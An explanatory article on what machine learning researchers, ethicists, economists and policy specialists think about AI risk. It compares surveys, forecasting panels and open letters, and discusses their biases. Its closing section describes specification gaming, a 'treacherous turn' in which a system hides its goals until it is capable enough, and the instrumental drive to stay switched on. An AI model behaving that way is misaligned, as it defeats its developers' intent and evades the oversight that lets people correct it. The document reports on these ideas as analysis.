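# What experts think about AI risk: agreement and disagreement among machine learning researchers, ethicists, economists and policy specialists

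## Who counts as an expert and how opinion is measured

Expert opinion on AI risk is what people with professional knowledge of artificial intelligence, or of the institutions it affects, believe about the harm it does and may do. The gravest possible outcomes have no precedent, so nobody can calculate their probability from past cases, but governments still have to make decisions that depend on it. Researchers have collected expert opinion systematically since the early 2010s. The research organisation AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Two widely publicised open letters appeared in 2023, and a standing panel has made monthly forecasts since the summer of 2025.

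Two of these studies can report very different figures for "AI risk" even if their respondents do not disagree about anything. The respondents may come from different professions or have different harms in mind. Sometimes the wording of the question accounts for most of the difference.

### The groups

Machine learning researchers at large design, train and test AI systems, and surveys usually identify them through their publications. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied. These researchers know what current methods can do and how quickly that has changed. Grace and colleagues caution that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape a technology.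 The category is also broad, so a specialist in image recognition counts the same as someone who studies deception in language models.

AI safety researchers work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that recast their concerns as engineering problems. These include how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check and how to stop a system from gaming the measure used to reward it. Some safety researchers work at the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but "laboratory staff" is a wider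 category. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, drew their laboratory staff at random from research and engineering employees, whether or not they worked on safety. Laboratory staff may see models before the public does, but their careers and often their finances also depend on the technology.

AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, privacy, labour and power in systems already in use. They draw their methods from computer science, applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. When a system causes harm, they are more likely to ask who deployed it, whose data it uses and whose interests it serves, whereas safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers are therefore well placed to judge who is being hurt now and how. The two fields share more people than their public quarrels suggest.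 Roytburg and Miller found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two relevant conference papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

Economists judge how a technology affects growth, employment, wages and inequality once it exists. Their training gives them no special insight into whether AI will reach a given level of ability, so Karger and colleagues described several levels to them and asked about each. They recruited economists who publish on AI, growth or technological change, conference speakers, members of leading departments, and people from a list of prominent economists that included Nobel laureates. Two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from that list.

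Policy specialists know how laws, regulators and international agreements work, and how they fail. Karger and colleagues looked for them in American think tanks, research institutions and government-affiliated organisations. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used broader criteria for the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, requiring either two years in a relevant post or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Safety researchers, ethics researchers and company employees can all meet these criteria, so a "policy" sample in one study may overlap heavily with a "safety" sample in another.

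Several studies also include superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes 60 superforecasters and more than 330 subject experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Their record makes superforecasters a useful comparison, but it is mostly on geopolitical questions, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to forecasting AI over several decades.

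### Three things called AI risk

Some AI risks are harms already occurring, such as discriminatory decisions, loss of privacy, and fraud with faked voices and images. Because cases already exist, experts argue about how widespread the harm is, what causes it and who should be held responsible, and hardly at all about its probability.

Large economic or political upheaval is a separate concern because it could matter enormously without killing anyone, and much of it could happen with AI systems working as their owners intended. Karger and colleagues asked how many adults will still be in the labour force in 2050 and how much wealth the richest tenth of households will hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a question on how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040.

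Then there is mass death or extinction. Here the word "catastrophe" causes trouble, because each study sets its own threshold.

| Study | Outcome | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Major harm event | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
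| Forecasting Research Institute | Global catastrophe | Death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or similar | Human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |

Saeri and colleagues would count a software failure that cost $150 billion and killed no one as catastrophic harm. A global catastrophe, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, would kill roughly 800 million people at today's population. An expert could therefore assign a high probability to catastrophic harm and a low probability to global catastrophe without contradiction.

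The wording about extinction is also ambiguous. AI Impacts says in the *FAQ* on its survey methods that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents put on literal extinction and how much on permanent disempowerment or other extremely bad outcomes. When given the chance, some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction.

### Five kinds of evidence

An expert survey is a questionnaire that a defined group answers once. Defining the group is a major advantage because organisers who know whom they invited can report how many people declined and how they differ from those who answered. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, which keeps the questionnaire short and reveals answers that depend on wording. A survey records opinion at one date and reveals little about why people hold their opinions. A single answer about the distant future also does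 not show whether the person is good at forecasting.

A forecasting panel repeatedly asks the same people for numerical forecasts. In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Comparing their answers shows how far they changed their minds, whereas two separate surveys might differ because different people replied. Researchers can also check a panel's accuracy, but only on questions whose date has passed, and a good forecast of next December's test results is weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2100.

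In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The exchange can clear up false disagreements, where two people had read a definition differently, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others. Seeing other answers may also draw people towards the average without good reason. The organisers choose the rule that defines "consensus". For questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, Saeri and colleagues set a strict one, requiring at least 90 per cent of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent to fall exactly on it. They applied no such rule to the severity of harm, where experts spread their probability over a range of outcomes.

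Signed statements are the best known evidence of expert opinion and the easiest to over-interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023, is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The list of signatories shows that some serious researchers worry about extinction, but not what share do, because it leaves out both those who declined to sign and those who never saw the statement.

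People who sign an open letter do not always agree with its text. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, most of them early signatories, and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and others wanted to catch the attention of regulators or give companies an excuse to slow down. These 37 volunteers cannot represent the tens of thousands of signatories, but their answers show that people signed for different reasons. Signatories are also not always experts. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include a teachers' union, a congress of Christian leaders and several campaign groups, and their support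 is evidence about politics more than about technical opinion.

Publications show what researchers do, without a survey. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. This method avoids refusals to answer and picks up habits that researchers might not report.

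The study has its own weaknesses. It labels authors by counting keywords, so those with longer records have more chances to use a term from the other list: 18 per cent of all authors count as mixed, compared with 51 per cent of those with two or more papers. The conference sample leaves out journals, company reports and preprints. Most importantly for measuring opinion, co-authorship records working relationships, and two people who have never written a paper together may have read each other's work closely and hold the same view of extinction risk.

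### Reading the numbers

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of some disaster and answer 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75 per cent. The median, the middle of the ordered list, is 5 per cent, and the mean, the total divided by ten, is 16 per cent. A journalist could also accurately report that four of the ten experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more. One or two extreme answers can change the mean a lot but have little effect on the median. If the highest answer rose from 75 to 99 per cent, the mean would rise to 18.4 per cent and the median would stay at 5. AI Impacts mostly reports medians for extinction, while Saeri and colleagues report means for catastrophic harm, so their figures differ partly because they use different averages.

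The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors in 2023 and 15 per cent answered, compared with 4 per cent for a similar survey by another team. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts about a questionnaire that took eight hours on average, and 147, or about 3 per cent, finished it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports only an estimated rate, about 10 per cent, because some participants did not hear of the survey by email.

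A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer a survey think like those who don't. When the two groups think differently, the results are distorted by selection bias. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom faced this problem in a survey of the early 2010s. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the version now online, quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called the exercise a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show whether sceptics had been less likely to respond.

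Researchers' estimates of the danger from AI can be biased in either direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that knowledge of the technical difficulties may raise these estimates, while career choice may lower them, since people who thought AI likely to end in disaster might have chosen other work.

AI Impacts tries to limit self-selection by paying respondents and by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole sample. This is good evidence that respondents strongly worried about AI do not drive the median, but the comparison cannot recover the views of someone like Dreyfus, who never filled in the form. Reweighting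 has a similar limit. Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to economists whose level of experience or continent was under-represented among their respondents, which corrects for differences in opinion only to the extent that they are correlated with those traits.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked others how likely this was within a fixed number of years. Answers to the first wording implied a wait of 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight, and an estimate based on only one of them is less reliable than its precision suggests.

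A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if some stated condition holds. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 20 per cent chance, and puts the risk of a disaster at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and 1 per cent if it is not. Her overall figure is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 per cent. A colleague gives rapid progress a 50 per cent chance, but puts the risk at 5 per cent in that case and 0.6 per cent otherwise, so his overall figure is also 2.8 per cent. On an ordinary questionnaire the two would seem to agree, though she mostly doubts that the technology will arrive soon and he mostly doubts that it will do much harm when it does. Karger and colleagues used conditional questions to separate those two doubts. The difference between her 10 per cent and her 1 per cent still does not isolate the effect of faster progress, because a world with rapid progress may also differ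 in other ways, such as how fiercely companies and governments compete.

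## What machine learning researchers say in surveys

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The median respondent, of the 170 who answered, gave a 50 per cent chance that machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person would exist by a date between 2040 and 2050. On average, respondents put the chance that this would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. For the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, the average was 18 per cent across all four groups but 8 per cent among the most cited authors.

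### The 2023 survey of AI authors

Later surveys drew on larger and better defined populations. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from their six chosen venues and found working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778, or 15 per cent, replied. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team had first offered $50 to one twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes.

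Almost all respondents estimated how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity in the long run. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Nearly all of them also received one of three more direct questions about extinction, which did not include the assumption.

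| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
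| Future AI advances causing the same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A minority of very high answers raises the means. On the general question, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 per cent chance.

The medians in these rows are logically inconsistent. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked the broader question. The same gap appeared in the 2022 survey, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a particular cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

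The general question errs in the other direction. It covers every extremely bad outcome and assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists, so its mean should, if anything, be higher than the others, but it is the lowest of the four. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, and someone who had already assigned 60 per cent to good and neutral ones had less left for extremely bad ones.

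It would therefore be a mistake to treat any one of these percentages as accurate to a few points. But under every wording, the median was 5 or 10 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more.

On the general question, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Nearly two thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremes. A newspaper could truthfully report either that two thirds of AI researchers expect good results or that more than a third see at least a 10 per cent chance of something like extinction, and many of the same people would be counted in both groups.

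Differences between groups of researchers were small. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5 per cent in both universities and industry. It was 10 per cent among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5 per cent among those who took it in Europe or North America. On the general question, 58 per cent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 56 per cent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 per cent of those with at least 20 years in their current field.

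Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 per cent on the extinction questions, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about it more, and Grace and colleagues point out that they cannot tell which from their data. One table in their paper shows a much wider gap on the general question, with 71 per cent of those who had thought more putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. That figure is hard to reconcile with another table, which gives a median of 5 per cent for the same group, so it is safer to rely on the smaller difference.

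Researchers' estimates have been fairly stable. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely good one fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in the later surveys. The share giving at least 10 per cent to an extremely bad outcome dropped from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, but answers to direct questions about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances showed no similar decline, with a mean of 15.7 per cent in 2022 and 16.2 per cent in 2023.

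Other surveys from these years produced similar or somewhat lower results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 conference authors answered a similar question, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36 per cent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The other 64 per cent disagreed, even though the statement claimed only that such a catastrophe was plausible.

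Respondents' expectations of future systems suggest where their worry comes from. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each one. Large majorities thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82 per cent) and would often surprise people (69 per cent). The only trait with a median below even odds was taking actions to attain power, which is central to much of the technical dispute about loss of control. Sixty-one per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

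### Two dates for nearly the same event

The questions about timing show most clearly how much wording can change these answers. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, and the combined forecast gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave that a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

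An occupation is a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, and the two dates should be close together. Respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, so slow adoption cannot explain the 69-year gap in 2023. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

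Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they note two differences in how they asked. Only the question about tasks began by telling respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came at the end of a series. Respondents had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. A person who has just been picturing the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all of them. (The answers to that question fell most often into the category of computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences.)

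A third method gave a date much nearer the earlier one. The team asked respondents how long they had worked in their branch of AI and how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time, then extrapolated. The median projection was 19 years. This method ignores acceleration, which most respondents said they had seen, and it projects when a single branch will reach human level, not when machines will be able to do everything. Still, researchers who reason from their own field arrive at roughly the 2040s, which makes 2116 the outlier and a poor choice to quote as the expert view of when AI will match people.

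Researchers form their survey answers partly on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. If this happens when they forecast automation, which they study, it is likely to happen when they estimate the risk of extinction, since most of them don't study it.

### What worries researchers most

The 2023 respondents worried more about the spread of false information than about extinction. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. Eighty-six per cent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 per cent, then dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, both at 73 per cent, and worsening inequality at 71 per cent.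 A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents expressing extreme concern.

A team at University College London found a similar ranking using an open question. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team revised them. Coders then sorted all 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

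The most common concern was deliberate use of AI to do harm, at 10.6 per cent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9 per cent, misinformation at 8.8 per cent and the effect on jobs at 7.1 per cent. Many other concerns, including bias, privacy, hype, unreliable performance and the concentration of power in a few companies, each accounted for around 4 or 5 per cent. Existential risk accounted for 3 per cent, or about a hundred people.

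In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, concludes from this that "Our survey suggests not". The data support a narrower conclusion, because the question allowed only one worry and so recorded only what each person put first. A researcher who thinks it almost certain that fake video will disrupt elections, and who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, could write "fake video" on the London form and "5 per cent" on the AI Impacts form without changing her mind. The figures of 3 per cent and 5 per cent also measure different things, since the first is a share of people and the second is a probability.

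Splitting the answers into 51 categories also makes concern about existential risk, at 3 per cent, look less common than it is. Even the most common worry drew only about three and a half times that share. A separate category for "alignment and control", which covers keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction, took another 4 per cent. Together the two make up at most 7 per cent, about the same as jobs. Some of those who wrote about malicious use may also have had very large harms in mind.

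When asked what worries them, most researchers evidently do not multiply the probability of a harm by the number of deaths it would cause. By that calculation, a 5 per cent chance of extinction equals about 400 million expected deaths, and it would be hard to rank hype or misinformation above it. Researchers may give more weight to harms they can already see or feel able to do something about. They may also not hold the 5 per cent estimate very firmly, having given it only because they were asked for a number. The London result is some evidence for this last explanation but cannot establish it, because nobody asked the same people both questions.

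The two samples differ too. O'Donovan and colleagues sampled people whose papers were posted since 2020 in four AI categories of a large online archive, where researchers share work before journals review it. This includes company researchers who never submit to journals, but also people in other sciences who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI's effects. A quarter of respondents worked in the United States, 11 per cent in the United Kingdom and 8 per cent in China. Only three quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

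The response rate was also lower than in the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who opened the questionnaire. They sent 99,516 invitations, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 completed forms, about 4 per cent. AI Impacts emphasises this contrast, adding that the London team does not appear to have tried to measure how non-respondents differed and that it excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. These are fair criticisms of the survey's precision, but they do little to weaken its ranking of risks. Existential risk would rank level with malicious use only if non-respondents were far more preoccupied with extinction than respondents, and critics of such surveys usually suspect that non-respondents are less preoccupied with it.

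The London respondents were, if anything, more optimistic about the balance of benefit and harm than those of 2023. Some 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks, compared with 57 per cent in a survey of the British public. Only 9 per cent of the researchers thought the risks greater. When picking likely harms from a list, researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also discuss a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who grouped people by how they rated both risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41 per cent, rated both as high, compared with 21 per cent of the public. Such mixed views are to be expected in a profession that is mostly optimistic but still puts the chance of extinction at several per cent.

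### Familiarity with the arguments

Many researchers may not know the case for taking catastrophe seriously. Severin Field asked 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* which ideas from AI safety they had come across, how they reacted to its main arguments and which objections they found convincing. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other as an agent that may escape control. The groups also disagreed about how important safety research is.

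Only 21 per cent of these experts had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the most basic ideas in the field. It holds that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried.

Field takes this as a sign that a gap in knowledge affects how people judge the risk, which fits the higher estimates that Grace and colleagues found among people who had thought more about the subject. But the influence could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it than people who find the premise silly. Many of these terms also come from a small community of writers, so recognising them partly reflects membership of that community. To separate the effect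 of knowledge from that of prior interest, one would have to give randomly chosen researchers the arguments to read and see whether their estimates changed.

Field's other main result depends less on this question. In the survey, 78 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and they must include a good number who had never heard of instrumental convergence. A person can agree with this statement while thinking a catastrophe very improbable, much as an engineer can think every bridge designer should worry about collapse without expecting one. The result is best read as agreement that the subject belongs in the field, rather than as an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

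The 2023 survey shows a similar mixture of views. In one question, Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system will follow its instructions exactly, even when they don't match what people intended. Of those who read it, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but on the whole they did not think it more valuable to work on now. Of the respondents to another question, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

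### Slower or faster

Researchers who accept that there is a risk can still disagree about what to do. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Five per cent chose much slower, 30 per cent somewhat slower, 27 per cent the current speed, 23 per cent somewhat faster and 16 per cent much faster. Slightly more respondents therefore favoured faster progress than slower progress. They agreed much more about research, with 70 per cent saying that society should give work on AI safety a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

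Opinion may have shifted considerably since 2023, when 35 per cent of respondents wanted slower progress. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

The comparison is loose. The 2023 survey did not offer stopping as an answer, and respondents were saying what would make them hopeful, not whether they backed a policy. A combined figure for "slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a few more months of testing with people who want the work to end. Above all, a headline share means little unless readers know who was invited, how many answered and the exact question. In 2023, wording alone moved the share of respondents who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more from 41 to 51 per cent. Without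 those details, Sandle's figure suggests that unease has spread among at least some researchers, but it cannot show that a majority of the profession wants a halt.

### Criticisms of the 2023 survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

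He is right about the question on long-run outcomes. It was also the only question in the survey that respondents could not skip, so anyone who rejected the assumption had to answer anyway or abandon the survey. But the objection does not apply to the three direct questions about extinction, which did not make that assumption. A respondent who thought high-level machine intelligence impossible could answer zero. The medians for these questions were no lower, so the assumption cannot explain the 5 per cent.

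Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He complained, as Scientific American also reported, that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and so drew attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think extinction is a serious concern, and that asking about it need not exclude other subjects. The survey's eleven scenarios support her second point, since they included misinformation, bias, inequality and the misuse of AI by governments, and several of these ranked above loss of control.

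Van Erven's criticism that the question names no mechanism still holds. One respondent who wrote 5 per cent may have been thinking of an engineered virus and another of a machine that seizes power, and the data would not show the difference. A policy that reduces one of those dangers may do nothing about the other. The version of the question that did name a cause, human inability to control AI, produced higher estimates but did not specify how people would lose control.

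O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as people with privileged access to the future, and hides the uncertainty and variety that are normal in science. The first criticism is a reasonable warning, and Grace and colleagues themselves note that subject experts have often forecast badly. The second applies more to headlines that report only "5 per cent" than to the survey itself. Grace and colleagues published the full spread of answers and describe the breadth of opinion as one of their main findings.

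Non-response is the most serious statistical problem, because 85 per cent of the people the team could reach did not reply. To look for bias, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 per cent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. Most of these traits had little connection with opinions about advanced AI, so correcting for them would change the results only slightly. But the comparison did not test for the most important possible bias, which is that people who worry about AI may have been keener to reply.

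In an online discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader raised the possibility of response bias and suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. The safety researcher Paul Christiano responded by asking how large the bias could be. If 18 per cent of invited researchers would give extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, and they were three times as likely to answer as the rest, they would supply 54 answers for every 82 from the others. They would then make up about 40 per cent of the sample, more than double their true share.

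Nobody has shown a bias of that size, and the largest gap the team measured, for people in industry, was a factor of about 1.6. About 1,030 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Even if no non-respondent agreed with them, they would make up more than one in twenty of all the authors the invitation could have reached. The survey therefore shows that more than a handful of researchers hold such views, but it does not establish that 38 per cent of the profession does.

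People who opened the survey and left are a smaller worry. Grace and colleagues report that 95 per cent of respondents finished, and that on average 96 per cent of those who saw an opinion question answered it. Those figures leave out 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing, and anyone who reacted as Dietterich did would probably be among them. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent, the share putting it at 10 per cent or more would fall from 38 to about 32 per cent. The smaller, better paid sample that the reader proposed would be an improvement, because with a thousand answers the random error is only about three percentage points, far less than the possible bias from the 85 per cent who did not respond.

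Critics have also pointed out that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risks from AI, paid for the research. Some researchers suspect that effective altruism, a movement with close ties to these funders and a strong interest in such risks, influenced the choice of questions. Grace replied that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. This is some evidence of her open-mindedness but little evidence about the questionnaire. The better defence is that the team registered its analysis in advance and published the questions and the anonymised data, so anyone can check for distortion. The funding is a poor reason to think the answers false, but it may well help to explain why the survey had four questions about extinction-level outcomes and none about, for example, the working conditions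 of the people who label training data.

Grace and colleagues concede the criticism about framing more fully than any other. They cite an earlier study in which members of the public estimated existential risk from AI and gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events and their odds. People who never deal with small probabilities may write "5 per cent" when they mean "not much". AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought most about the subject gave higher estimates, whereas this explanation predicts lower ones. But Grace and colleagues did not show their own respondents any such examples, and they accept that a similar effect might apply to those respondents.

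## The dispute among technical researchers over loss of control

The 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely people were to lose control of advanced AI with disastrous results, but not how that would happen. Safety researchers have a fairly definite account, which starts from the way companies build AI systems now and does not assume that the machines hate people. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about it, though they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have since become two of the most prominent people warning that AI could destroy humanity. LeCun considers any estimate of the danger a wild guess but thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

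### The case for alarm

The argument begins with machines that outperform people at most intellectual work, including building better machines. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the leading companies are trying to build AI that improves itself, and that success could make already fast progress uncontrollable. He thinks agents smarter than any living person could arrive within a couple of years. AI already does much of the routine work of AI development. By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. But research also involves deciding what to try and judging the results, so the figure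 does not show that Claude could carry on without the engineers.

Greater ability would be less worrying if developers could set a system's goals precisely, but they cannot write goals into a modern AI system the way a programmer writes a rule. Instead, they reward the behaviour they want during training and adjust the system to produce more of it. What the system learns may match their intentions only in situations like those it trained in. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe two ways this can go wrong. In specification gaming, a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. One boat-racing program, for example, learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well during training but differently once it is capable enough. This is hard to detect with ordinary testing, because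 a system with good goals and one hiding its goals until then give the same answers.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that the field has no reliable remedy, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026). A slightly wrong goal matters more in a very capable system because of instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek resources and stay switched on regardless of the goal.

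Careful testing might catch many such faults, but it takes time, and each company fears that a less careful rival will use that time to get ahead. Benton thinks this pushes all of them to invest too little in safety. This pressure was visible in early 2026, when the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused its terms on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks.

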